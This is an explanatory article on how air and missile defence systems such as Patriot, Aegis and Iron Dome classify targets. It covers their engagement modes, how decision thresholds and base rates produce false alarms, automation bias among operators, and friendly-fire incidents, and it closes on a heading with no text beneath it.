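# Automated Threat Classification in Air and Missile Defence: False Alarms, Classification Errors and Automation Bias

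## How an air and missile defence system decides what to fire at

Air and missile defence is the detection and destruction of hostile aircraft, missiles, rockets and drones before they reach their targets. A modern system combines a radar, a computer and guided missiles. Besides working out where to aim, the computer estimates what each object in the air is and whose it is, ranks the dangerous ones, and either recommends a shot to a human operator or fires unless the operator stops it. Two long-serving American systems, Patriot and Aegis, work this way. Patriot, which the U.S. Army first fielded in 1984, travels on trucks and defends places on land such as airfields. Aegis, the U.S. Navy's shipborne counterpart, dates from the same decade. Both have shot down aircraft that were no threat, and Patriot batteries killed three friendly airmen in 2003.

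Most of the public detail about the firing sequence comes from Army manuals. The U.S. Army (2020) divides the sequence into six actions: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess the result. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes the sequence in much more detail, down to individual switches. The Army wrote most of it before Patriot could shoot at ballistic missiles, the software has changed several times since, and the exact numerical settings were secret even then. But the logic is clear enough to follow one object through the sequence. Suppose the object is an allied fighter flying home to an airfield that a Patriot battery defends, and its transponder, the radio that answers friend-or-foe questions, has failed.

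### From echo to track

Patriot's radar has a non-rotating antenna that steers its beam electronically across a fixed sector, which planners point towards the greatest expected threat. During set-up, the crew sets how low the radar searches so that it does not scan hillsides unnecessarily. Within those limits, the software alone determines whether a radar echo counts as an object. Operators can narrow the search further, but they may then detect a target late or not at all.

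The system combines repeated detections of an object into a track, a running estimate of its position and motion. The battery sends each track to a battalion coordination centre, where software compares it with tracks from other batteries and neighbouring units. If the track matches one of these, the software retrieves the information the other units have on the object, including any identity they have assigned. If nothing matches, the software opens a new file. Matching depends on every radar having an accurate position and alignment, so a surveying mistake made on the day the battery arrived can disrupt it. When there are more tracks than available files, the software drops the tracks it ranks as least threatening. Operators have a small role at this stage. They can delete a track, or look at the raw radar trace and judge whether it shows a real target, a jammer or clutter.

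### What it is, and whose it is

Classification means deciding what kind of object a track is, such as a ballistic missile, a cruise missile or an aircraft. Identification means deciding whose object it is: friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The two overlap in official usage. The U.S. Army's 2020 manual treats classification as a task within identification, and lists nationality among the things that classification establishes. Discrimination is the separate job of telling a warhead from decoys and debris, and matters mainly against ballistic missiles.

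Classification and identification rest on different evidence. Speed, height and the shape of the flight path provide much of the evidence for classification. Identification needs evidence of allegiance, which a radar echo does not provide. A wrong classification can also determine the identification by itself, because once the software has labelled an aircraft as a missile diving at the battery, nobody expects it to be friendly.

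Identification friend or foe (IFF) supplies some of the missing evidence. The radar sends a coded radio question, and the transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded answer. In the 1987 Patriot software, a valid reply in Mode 4, a military mode, made the track a "true friend" at once, even if an operator had already labelled it as something else. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence, since a transponder can be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong codes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes a 1991 Navy training manual, which warns that IFF equipment may well be faulty but instructs crews who are short of time and have no correct reply that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy."

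When a track gave no Mode 4 reply, the Patriot software scored it, adding points when it met the criteria for a friend and subtracting them when it broke the rules. Every few seconds, the software converted the total into a label: friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. Operators could overrule the label. A track gained points for flying along a safe-passage corridor, a route that planners set aside for friendly aircraft, and for keeping to a set speed rule. It lost points for entering a prohibited or restricted block of airspace, and commanders could also authorise the software to treat jamming or a sudden "pop-up" into radar view as signs of an enemy. The point values came in three sets, for peacetime, raised alert and war. The Army preferred automatic scoring to manual identification because it was faster and more consistent, provided that the criteria were well chosen.

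The corridor matters a great deal for the fighter with the dead transponder. On the right route, it may score enough points to be classified as an assumed friend. If battle damage or a storm pushes it out of the corridor and across a restricted area, its score falls, even though the radar has measured its flight perfectly. The score measures how well an aircraft follows the airspace rules, and a friendly aircraft in trouble may follow them as badly as an enemy aircraft.

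### Permission and urgency

Whether the system may fire at a track depends on both the track's identity and the rules of engagement, the orders that lay down when a unit may use force. The software receives these rules as a "weapons control status", which higher headquarters sets for the whole sector or for particular blocks of airspace. Tracks identified as friends never qualify as targets. Under "weapons free", the 1987 system could automatically engage both unknown and hostile tracks. Under "weapons tight", it could automatically engage only hostile ones. Under "weapons hold", it could not engage any automatically, though the crew could still fire on a hostile track by hand. The default was weapons tight. If our fighter has scored as unknown, the system can therefore fire on it automatically under weapons free but not under the other two settings, and a planner may have chosen the setting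 before the fighter took off.

Next, the software works out what each eligible track could hit, and how soon. Planners give it a list of defended assets, ranked from 1 to 8 in importance. For each track it then computes the time left in which a launch would still be of use:

*time to last launch = time for the target to reach the asset − flight time of the interceptor*

If a track is 90 seconds from the airfield and an interceptor needs 35 seconds to meet it, that leaves 55 seconds to launch. A negative result means that the target could arrive before the interceptor does. The calculation assumes that the track will turn and attack, so a friendly aircraft flying home can look urgent merely because it is close to its base. The software sorts the targets into a queue, first by the importance of the threatened asset and then by time, and re-evaluates the queue every second.

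### Decision, launch and abort

Two people sit at the battery's main consoles. One starts and monitors engagements, and the other is responsible for making sure that friendly aircraft are not engaged. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends an engagement and a person must authorise it, in Patriot's case by selecting the target and pressing a button. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual calls the minimum time allowed for this the "operator override time", which the crew could set anywhere from 0 to 30 seconds. A target must stay in the queue, visible to the operator, for at least that long before the system may engage it, so a setting of zero guarantees no time for review.

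The battery crew may also lack the authority to approve a shot. The U.S. Army's 2020 manual describes a "kill chain" of commanders who can authorise engagements, and calls for that authority to sit at the lowest level possible. This has not always been the practice. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Air Force took engagement authority away from Patriot units after the 2003 shootdowns, even for self-defence, and still held it at the time of writing.

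Just before launch, the software picks a launcher and sends one more IFF interrogation. A valid reply in Mode 4 cancels the engagement, and a valid reply in Mode 1 or 3A puts it on hold. If the battery's own IFF equipment is out of action, the system skips this check and continues the engagement. The check doesn't protect the fighter in our example, because the fault that lost it points earlier also prevents it from replying now.

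After launch, an operator can still abort the interceptor while it is in flight. In the 1987 system, switching off the radar's transmissions also destroyed any interceptors in the air, but it made the battery lose all its tracks. The next step is to assess whether the target was destroyed and whether there is time for another shot.

### The operating modes of Patriot and Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems' modes, which closely resemble each other. The Navy's term "doctrine" here means a set of rules that the crew switches on in the software.

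| Function | Patriot | Aegis | Part left to the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | An operator assigns each track an identity from its location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions | The same | Judging every track |
| Automatic identification | One mode: software assigns the identity from the same four cues | Three doctrines, usable singly or together: one sends IFF questions within a chosen area, one assigns identities from location, speed, IFF and course, and one removes presumed false tracks, such as weather, from the display | Monitoring and correcting |
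| Semi-automatic engagement | Software identifies and ranks threatening targets | "Auto SM" (for Standard Missile): software picks out threatening targets and notifies the crew | Firing by hand |
| Automatic engagement | Software engages threats that meet set parameters | "Auto-Special": the same | Halting the engagement |

Patriot has separate switches for identification and engagement. A crew can let the software identify every track and still decide whether to fire, but the person who authorises the shot is then relying on the software's label. The Aegis doctrine that clears false tracks from the display carries a different risk, because a crew cannot easily question the removal of a track it no longer sees.

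The Army and Navy also used similar equipment differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, as Kahn and colleagues report, whereas the Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying a track and trained them to expect equipment faults. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles* describes a newer US handbook that distinguishes "automation", which covers routine, repetitive tasks, from "autonomy", which depends on context and is subject to rules of engagement, civilian risk and legal accountability. According to the handbook, more autonomy is likely to be allowed in combat than over the homeland.

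### Why automatic modes exist

The main argument for automatic fire is that operators have little time. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a course presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives rough times for the steps of a Patriot engagement: 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the officer and assistant to verify and identify it, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load the missile's data, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds. An Iraqi Al Samoud missile flew for three to four minutes and an Al Hussein for six to seven, and the interceptor needs part of that time for its own flight.

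On these numbers a crew can probably handle one missile, but if ten arrived at once, checking them one after another at 10 to 60 seconds each would take between 100 seconds and ten minutes. Hawley, who is not enthusiastic about automatic fire, accepts that a saturation attack, with many ballistic missiles arriving together, could overwhelm people who insist on approving each shot. He also considers the ballistic missile engagement process too complex and too short for direct human control. The U.S. Army expects enemies to mix ballistic missiles with cruise missiles and drones so that they arrive almost together from different directions. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* describes the Army's air defenders as facing the largest such fight in the country's history.

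The consequences of error seem to support the same conclusion. Bertuccelli estimated that failing to launch could kill thousands of people and that a mistaken launch would kill fewer than ten. The first estimate is more plausible for a chemical or nuclear warhead hitting a city than for a conventional one, and the second holds if the missile hits a combat jet but not if it hits an airliner.

An engineer at Patriot's prime contractor once told Hawley that the designers had adapted the engagement logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, and that conversation is the evidence for this origin. Safeguard was the first operational American anti-ballistic-missile system, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s and then gave up under arms control. Its job was to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once it had permission to start, the computer ran most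 of the battle. Hawley thinks that was reasonable, because people would tolerate a very high risk of error in a nuclear war and because there was little at that altitude to confuse with a warhead.

Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly fighters patrol, tankers refuel them, and damaged aircraft return along corridors. Cruise missiles and drones can come from any direction and may fly much as aircraft do. Hawley judged that Patriot was considerably more likely than Safeguard to misclassify or misidentify an object, and he called its algorithms "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The inherited mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to steer an engagement once it had begun.

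The U.S. Army wavered on whether Patriot units should use automatic mode. Hawley recalls that the tactical guidance when Patriot was first fielded was not to use it. Yet the Army's February 1987 manual lists automatic as the preferred engagement mode, on the ground that future conflicts would be intense. Both can be right if the guidance changed in the three years between. The hesitation ended with the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. By Hawley's account, the Army came home trusting it far too much.

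### Errors of the classifier and errors of the crew

A false alarm occurs when the system labels a harmless object as a threat or reports a threat where there is no object. In 2003 a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar emissions and so threatens the air defence radar. A missed threat is a real threat that the system labels as harmless or does not detect, such as a cruise missile that approaches from behind a Patriot radar, outside its assigned sector.

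Automation bias occurs when operators rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues describe two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. They report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no alert. For example, a crew might let a cruise missile through because it never appeared in the queue, even though a neighbouring unit had reported it by radio.

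In semi-automatic mode, a false alarm can kill someone only if the crew accepts it, so a wrongful shot requires both a machine error and a commission error by the crew. In automatic mode, the machine error is enough if the crew does not step in before the override time runs out or the interceptor arrives.

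## How a threat label is computed and why most alarms can be false

Software labels a track by comparing sensor measurements with those typical of a missile or hostile aircraft. Most alarms can be false even when this comparison is very accurate, because harmless aircraft usually far outnumber real threats. In Iraq in 2003, coalition aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every enemy ballistic missile that Patriot engaged.

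### What the sensors can measure

The software uses a track's successive positions to calculate its speed, its course and whether it is climbing or diving. This is enough to distinguish an airliner from a ballistic missile falling from the edge of space at several times the speed of sound. But a cruise missile may fly at an airliner's speed, and a fighter can dive steeply towards a radar because its home airfield lies behind the radar.

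The radar echo can also reveal an aircraft's engine type, as *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) explains. Radar waves that enter a jet engine's intake bounce off the spinning fan blades, and the motion of the blades shifts the waves' frequency in a pattern characteristic of the engine. Fighters have small, fast fans and transports have large, slow ones, so the pattern should at least separate those two groups. But it identifies only the engine, and the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport used the same one, while F-16 fighters did not all use the same type. The method also works only from certain angles.

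An ordinary radar pulse lasts about a microsecond and so is about 300 metres long, which makes an aircraft look like a blob. Pulses of a few nanoseconds could distinguish separate parts of the airframe. When the Office wrote, such radars were still in development, and they would need a catalogue of how every potentially hostile aircraft looks from every direction.

IFF can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly. Passive receivers can recognise an aircraft by its radar and radio signals, as long as it transmits. If a surveillance aircraft's radar detects a jet taking off from an enemy airfield, that is strong evidence that the jet belongs to the enemy. But the radar may lose the jet behind a mountain or fail to distinguish it from a friendly aircraft flying close by, and when a distinct echo reappears, its origin is no longer known.

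Liebhaber and Feher (2002), in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarise studies of how US Navy crews with experience on Aegis ships weigh this evidence. The studies identified 18 cues, and a participant typically used six to 13 of them to assess an aircraft. The six they weighted most heavily were, in order, origin, IFF, intelligence reports, altitude, closeness to a commercial air route, and radar emissions. Speed, course and manoeuvres ranked lower. The participants relied most on evidence of whose aircraft it was, which is also the evidence most likely to be missing.

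### Fixed rules and the harmless objects they catch

The simplest way to turn measurements into a label is a fixed rule. One rule might label an object a missile if it flies faster than a set speed, descends at more than a set angle and heads for the radar. Another might add or subtract points for each measurement, as Patriot's 1987 software did to determine whether an aircraft was friendly.

Liebhaber and Feher built a points system from the Navy data. It starts with a baseline threat rating for the track's apparent aircraft type, on a scale from 1 to 7, and adjusts the rating for each cue. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. The system checks the six most heavily weighted cues first and stops unless one of them is unexpected. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced sailors and fell within the range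 of the sailors' ratings.

That result shows that the program imitates experts fairly well, but not that the experts were right. In the same studies, participants stuck with their first idea of what an aircraft was even when some data contradicted it, and in about 36% of such cases they gave an explanation for the odd reading. They also reacted more to single important cues than to the overall pattern. A program that copies their ratings may also copy some of these habits.

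A more basic weakness of fixed rules is that they give the same label to everything within their limits. Engineers usually base a rule on what the threat looks like, then broaden it to allow for variants, measurement error and enemy weapons that nobody has observed closely. If an anti-radiation missile may approach at anything from 400 to 2,000 knots and at any angle of descent over ten degrees, a rule with those limits will catch nearly all such missiles. It will also catch a fast jet descending to land near the battery, even when the radar and software have no faults. Patriot's rule for anti-radiation missiles caught a British Tornado in 2003.

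Narrowing the limits would exclude some of the jets and some of the missiles. How far to narrow them depends on how many of each are in the sky and how bad it would be to misclassify each, and a rule that describes only the threat includes neither factor.

### The likelihood-ratio threshold

Statistical decision theory brings them in. The standard rule is to label a track hostile when

*p(measurements | hostile) / p(measurements | harmless) > (prior odds of harmless) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed threat)*

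The vertical bar means "given". The fraction on the left is the likelihood ratio. Its top, *p(measurements | hostile)*, is the probability of getting these measurements from a hostile object, and its bottom is the probability of getting them from a harmless one. A ratio of 20 means that hostile objects produce such measurements 20 times as often as harmless ones do. The prior odds of harmless are the number of harmless objects for each hostile one before anyone looks at the measurements. If 90% of tracks are harmless, the odds are 9. The last term compares how bad the two errors are, and equals 2 if shooting down a friendly aircraft is twice as bad as letting an enemy through.

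The rule follows from comparing the expected loss of each label, assuming that correct labels incur no loss. The expected loss from calling a track hostile is the probability that it is harmless times the loss from a false alarm. The expected loss from calling it harmless is the probability that it is hostile times the loss from a missed threat. The hostile label is the better choice when the first product is smaller. By Bayes's theorem, the odds that a track is hostile after the measurements equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Substituting this into the comparison and rearranging gives the rule above.

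James Ralston of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, applied this theory to air defence in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (1999). He used four sources of evidence: IFF, visual observation, recognition of the target from its radar echo or emissions, and reports over a data network. He invented the performance figures, but they show how the evidence combines. In his example, 90% of hostile aircraft and 40% of friendly ones give no IFF reply, so no reply has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4, or only 2.25. A hostile reading has a ratio of 5 from a visual observer, 6 from target recognition and 4 from the network. If the four sources are independent, their ratios multiply, and a track with all four pointing to an enemy has a ratio of 270.

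Ralston's software had five labels, from "hostile" through three grades of "unknown" to "friend", and only "hostile" would normally lead to an engagement. With 90% of tracks friendly and a heavy penalty for wrongly calling a friend hostile, the threshold for "hostile" came to 81. The four sources can produce 54 combinations of readings, and on his figures only two exceed that threshold. Both combine IFF silence, a hostile visual identification and a hostile target recognition with a network report that is either hostile or inconclusive. The system would then label only about 13% of enemy aircraft "hostile", along with 0.06% of friendly ones. It would label another 65% of enemy aircraft "unknown, assume enemy".

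Ralston then raised the share of friendly tracks to 99%, which he thought could happen after a few days of a successful air campaign. This raises the prior odds from 9 to 99 and, with the two kinds of error weighted as before, the threshold from 81 to 891. Since no combination of readings can exceed 270, the software should never label anything hostile. Ralston accepts that "never engage" is the right rule when sensors are this poor and enemies this rare. When he assumed equal numbers of friends and enemies, and treated calling an enemy a friend as just as serious as calling a friend an enemy, many more combinations led to a hostile label.

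A points system can follow the same mathematics, because adding points is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios if each point value is the logarithm of the matching ratio. Patriot's separate point values for peacetime and war look like a rough adjustment for the different odds. It is impossible to tell from public documents whether those values were close to correct.

The calculation depends on accurate inputs. Ralston expected the sensor figures to be the hardest to obtain, because performance varies with range, altitude and viewing angle, and he suggested using a panel of experts as a stopgap. He left commanders to judge how serious each kind of error would be. Multiplying the ratios also requires the sources to be independent. If a network report labels an aircraft "probably hostile" because another battery also got no IFF reply, multiplying the two ratios counts one broken transponder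 as two separate pieces of evidence.

### The trade-off curve between the two errors

With a given set of sensors, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed threats. A curve can show this trade-off by plotting the share of hostile tracks labelled hostile against the share of harmless tracks labelled hostile at every possible threshold. It rises from the bottom left corner to the top right. Radar engineers have long used the same kind of curve, called the "receiver operating characteristic", to describe echo detection.

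Ralston shows how to construct the curve for identification. His 54 combinations of readings allow about 10 quadrillion possible rules, since a rule could treat any subset of the combinations as hostile. Only 55 of these rules are efficient. The first treats no combination as hostile, and each later rule adds the one with the next-highest likelihood ratio, until all are treated as hostile. No other rule can catch more enemies for the same share of misidentified friends. To choose among the 55, a commander also needs to know the prior odds and how harmful each kind of error is.

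In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot operated at the "never hostile" end of the curve against aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the batteries were on permanent weapons hold against aircraft. Friendly pilots strayed into Army air defence areas many times, and no ground-based missile hit any of them. Patriot also contributed essentially nothing to defence against enemy aircraft, but this mattered little because the coalition controlled the sky.

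Overly strict precautions against friendly fire can also cause deaths. A companion chapter, *Avoiding Fratricide* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993), sketches total losses as a U-shaped curve. As precautions increase, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise, so total losses are lowest somewhere in the middle. The sketch has no numbers, and good examples of excessive precautions raising total losses are hard to find. The chapter mentions an allegation that strict identification rules in 1991 let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down an American jet, but the Pentagon thought a surface-to-air missile had probably brought the jet down. An earlier Defense Science Board task force, which met until late 1995, also concluded that friendly fire can never be entirely prevented, only reduced to a practical minimum.

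Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. Ralston added three sources, also mediocre, to his original four: whether the aircraft followed the airspace rules, where it had come from, and whether anyone had seen it act in a hostile way. At the setting that catches half of all enemy aircraft, the share of friendly aircraft labelled hostile fell from about 1% to about 0.2%. The improvement again depends on the new sources being independent of the old ones.

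### The base rate in Iraq, 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the invasion of Iraq. Over 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If each sortie counts as one harmless object, about 0.02% of the observed objects were threats, a share known as the base rate.

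Suppose that the classifier was excellent. Let it label 99% of the missiles correctly and wrongly label a friendly aircraft as a missile on only 0.1% of sorties. Both percentages are assumptions, since the Board's public summary gives no error rates and the full report is classified. The expected results are:

*correct threat labels = 9 × 0.99 ≈ 8.9*

*false threat labels = 41,000 × 0.001 = 41*

*positive predictive value = 8.9 / (8.9 + 41) ≈ 18%*

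The positive predictive value is the share of threat labels that are correct. A classifier that correctly labels 99.9% of friendly sorties could still be wrong in more than four out of five of its missile reports. An operator told only that the system was "99% accurate" would have no reason to expect this.

Improving the detection rate would hardly help, because even at 100% there would be nine correct threat labels and 41 false ones. The only effective change is to reduce the false-alarm rate. For 90% of threat labels to be correct, the system could raise only one false alarm alongside the nine correct labels, a rate of about 1 in 41,000 sorties. Such a low rate would be hard to prove in advance. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that an error occurs less than once in 41,000 trials takes about 123,000 trials without an error, which is three times as many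 flights as in the whole campaign.

Counting each sortie once also understates the problem, because several Patriot units might track the same aircraft. Up to 40 American and 22 allied units were in the region, and the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions", which is roughly 41,000 sorties multiplied by 60 units. This is an upper limit, since no single unit could see the whole theatre. But even if only one observation in a million produced a false label, 2.5 million observations would produce two or three. Software that updates its labels every few seconds gives each aircraft more chances to be mislabelled. These chances are not fully independent, since a broken transponder affects every battery that queries it. For the same reason, agreement between two batteries may be weaker evidence than it seems.

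The actual outcome was better than the 18% in the example. Patriot units fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, so if those were the only mistaken engagements, nine out of 11, or 82%, were against real missiles. But this compares shots with labels. An operator's veto or a commander's order can stop a false label from leading to a shot, and the Board's summary doesn't count labels that didn't lead to one. One wrongful engagement in about 20,000 sorties would be a very low error rate for most machines, but the wrongful engagements in this campaign killed three airmen.

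### Why one setting cannot suit both a quiet sky and a mass raid

The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's way of operating was a poor match for Iraq. The system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software, as they would have to in a heavy missile attack. The threshold rule shows how much the situation in Iraq differed from such an attack.

Suppose commanders consider a missed missile three times as bad as a false alarm. In Iraq, the prior odds that an object was harmless were 41,000 to 9, or about 4,560 to 1. Dividing by three gives a threshold of about 1,520, so the software should report a missile only when a missile would be at least 1,520 times as likely as an aircraft to produce the measurements.

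If 100 missiles arrive in a raid while ten friendly aircraft are in the air, the prior odds that an object is harmless are 10 to 100, or 0.1, and the threshold falls to about 0.033. The software should then report a missile unless the measurements fit an aircraft more than 30 times better than they fit a missile.

The table below shows the results of each setting, assuming that the software reduces all the evidence to a single score and that missile scores and aircraft scores follow separate bell curves of equal width. The curves are just far enough apart to allow the 99% detection rate and 0.1% false alarm rate used above.

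| | Threshold set for Iraq (about 1,520) | Threshold set for the raid (about 0.033) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of missiles labelled as threats | 91% | 99.96% |
| Friendly aircraft labelled as threats | 1 in 41,000 | 1 in 53 |
| Iraq, 9 missiles: expected number missed | 0.8 | 0.004 |
| Iraq, 41,000 sorties: expected false alarms | 1 | 770 |
| Raid, 100 missiles: expected number missed | 9 | 0.04 |
| Raid, 10 friendly aircraft: expected false alarms | 0.0002 | 0.2 |

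The Iraq setting would leave about nine of the hundred missiles without a threat label. If the batteries in Iraq had used the raid setting, they would have reported about 770 friendly flights as missiles, or about 25 a day. Even in the type of raid it was designed for, the raid setting would mislabel a friendly aircraft about once in every five raids. The rule allows this because there are so many missiles.

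The strict setting would probably produce more false alarms than the bell curves predict. A false alarm that happens once in tens of thousands of flights is likely to involve something unusual, such as a damaged aircraft or a pilot who has strayed out of the corridor, rather than an extreme value of ordinary measurement noise. Such cases tend to be more common than a bell curve implies.

The relative harm of the two errors matters as much as the odds. Bertuccelli's estimates of the deaths from each error would make a miss at least a few hundred times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were 500 times as bad, the threshold for Iraq would be only about 9, and the assumed classifier with 41 false alarms would be close to the best choice. Someone who expected chemical warheads could therefore defend a setting that seems reckless to someone who expected small conventional ones. The Board notes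 that concern about chemical warheads shaped how Patriot units fought in 2003.

Ralston proposed changing the threshold as the situation changes. The calculation is quick, but it relies on somebody's estimate of how many enemies are about to appear, which may be out of date within minutes when a raid begins. Many friendly aircraft may also be in the air during the raid. On 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American fighters during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The incident shows that a heavy attack can coincide with a large friendly presence in the air, but it may not have been an error by a missile battery's software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at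 least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible.

Commanders can also raise the base rate of hostile aircraft by restricting where friendly aircraft fly. The Office of Technology Assessment describes missile engagement zones, strips of airspace that friendly aircraft must avoid except along set corridors. Nearly everything inside such a zone is hostile, so even a crude rule will usually classify aircraft correctly. The method suits short-range missiles, but a zone covering Patriot's much longer range would have left little room for friendly fighters in Europe.

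Kelsey Atherton explains in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* that US Army Patriot crews may now engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. The manual-mode rule protects a friendly aircraft only if the software classifies it correctly, because an aircraft misclassified as an anti-radiation missile falls under the automatic procedure.

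### Iron Dome and the machine-gun fire of March 2018

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, is an example of a system with a deliberately low threshold. It estimates where a rocket will land and intercepts those heading for populated areas. Late on 25 March 2018, batteries in southern Israel fired a series of interceptors and sirens sent thousands of people to shelters, although no rockets had been launched. The system had misclassified machine-gun fire as a launch during a live-fire exercise by Hamas, which governed Gaza.

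The next day Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, told reporters that an air force inquiry had found neither human nor technical error, according to Ynet's *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*. He said the system was oversensitive and the crew had five seconds to decide about an apparent threat five kilometres away. *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018) reports that the military had raised the sensitivity because of demonstrations planned in Gaza for the following weeks.

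In terms of the threshold rule, the military had raised its estimate of how likely a rocket was and had treated a missed rocket as far worse than a wasted interceptor. Haimovich also told Ynet that in calm periods he would intercept things that he would leave alone in an emergency. This lower threshold would make sense if interceptors are plentiful in peacetime and scarce in war, because a false alarm then does much less harm in peacetime. That difference would have to outweigh the prior odds, which alone would call for a higher threshold in calm periods because rockets are rarer.

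Yet the false alarm cost between half a million and a million dollars, at around $50,000 per interceptor. Counts of the interceptors vary from ten, in Ahronheim's report, to about 20, in Gross's *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*. Gross adds that people may learn to ignore real sirens after repeated false ones. Beyond the price of the interceptors, a false alarm also risks starting a fight. The army shelled two Hamas positions that night, possibly because it mistakenly believed the gunfire had been aimed at Israel.

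Before Haimovich spoke, unnamed defence sources gave The Jewish Chronicle a different explanation, reported in *Systems malfunction thought to have triggered multiple missile launch towards Gaza* (2018). They said that another sensor feeding the system had probably malfunctioned. The official account may also overstate how closely the gunfire resembled a missile. Haimovich said that it had behaved like a ballistic missile in every way, but if that were literally true, the likelihood ratio would have been high and the system would probably have fired at its normal setting too. The raised sensitivity could have made the difference only if the resemblance was partial.

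Still, the military's explanation is plausible. Gunfire in Gaza had also set off an Iron Dome interceptor in November 2015, and Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) attributed that launch to upgrades that had made the system highly sensitive. A bad sensor reading and a low threshold could also have combined in 2018, since a low threshold accepts weaker evidence, including evidence from a faulty sensor. The inquiry took less than a day, Ahronheim calls it preliminary, and the press reports contain no radar data that would distinguish the two causes.

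"No human or technical error" may accurately describe the crew and the equipment, if both did what the settings required. The military had chosen beforehand a sensitivity that made the false alarm more likely, and Haimovich defended that choice afterwards. Retraining the crew or repairing the radar would not have changed that choice.

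## Telling warheads from decoys

Iron Dome and Patriot hit their targets inside the atmosphere, where air resistance soon separates heavy objects from light ones. A defence against intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) usually has to hit the warhead in space, where debris and any decoys travel with it. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an American Physical Society study, quotes a 2012 National Academies report that called discrimination (telling the warhead from the other objects) the most formidable challenge in this kind of defence.

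### What sensors can measure in space

An ICBM's engines burn for three to five minutes. The warhead then separates and coasts through space, for 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the US mainland. Engineers call this the midcourse phase. The spent rocket stage, scraps of insulation and any decoys coast along with the warhead. In air, drag would slow each object at a rate of

*deceleration = ½ × air density × speed² × drag coefficient × frontal area / mass*

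In the atmosphere, an object with the warhead's size and shape but a hundredth of its mass would slow a hundred times as sharply from drag. In space there is almost no air, so drag is negligible, and gravity accelerates light and heavy objects equally. Even perfect radar tracking there would not show which object is the heavy one.

The software has to rely on appearance instead. Radar measures how strongly an object reflects radio waves and how the reflection changes as the object spins or tumbles. An infrared sensor measures the heat an object gives off, which depends on its temperature, size and surface. A warhead is only about a metre long and can resemble a piece of the rocket that launched it to both kinds of sensor. An attacker can also add decoys or change how the warhead looks. The kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that steers into the target, first detects the objects as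 points of light about a minute before impact. It can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

Warheads are much easier to tell from decoys during re-entry, because drag returns at an altitude of about 100 km. But according to the American Physical Society, the air strips away light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. An interceptor averaging two kilometres a second would cover 20 km in that time, so a defence that waits for the air to remove the decoys needs interceptors close to every place it protects.

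### Matching objects against expectations

The best public description of discrimination software comes from *Missile Defense* (2002), the report of an investigation by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. It describes a program that the contractor TRW wrote for a prototype kill vehicle. The program extracted characteristics, or "features", from each object's infrared signal and compared them with the features that a warhead and each kind of decoy should show at that point in the flight. TRW produced these reference data by simulation. The program then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead.

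The ranking can be badly wrong even if the sensor works perfectly. Suppose the reference data give the warhead an average brightness of 10 and a decoy an average of 14, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An object that measures 11 is then about 55 times as likely to be the warhead as the decoy. But if the real warhead is warmer than the simulation assumed and measures 13, the software would calculate that it is about 55 times as likely to be the decoy, and reject it.

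### The dispute over IFT-1A

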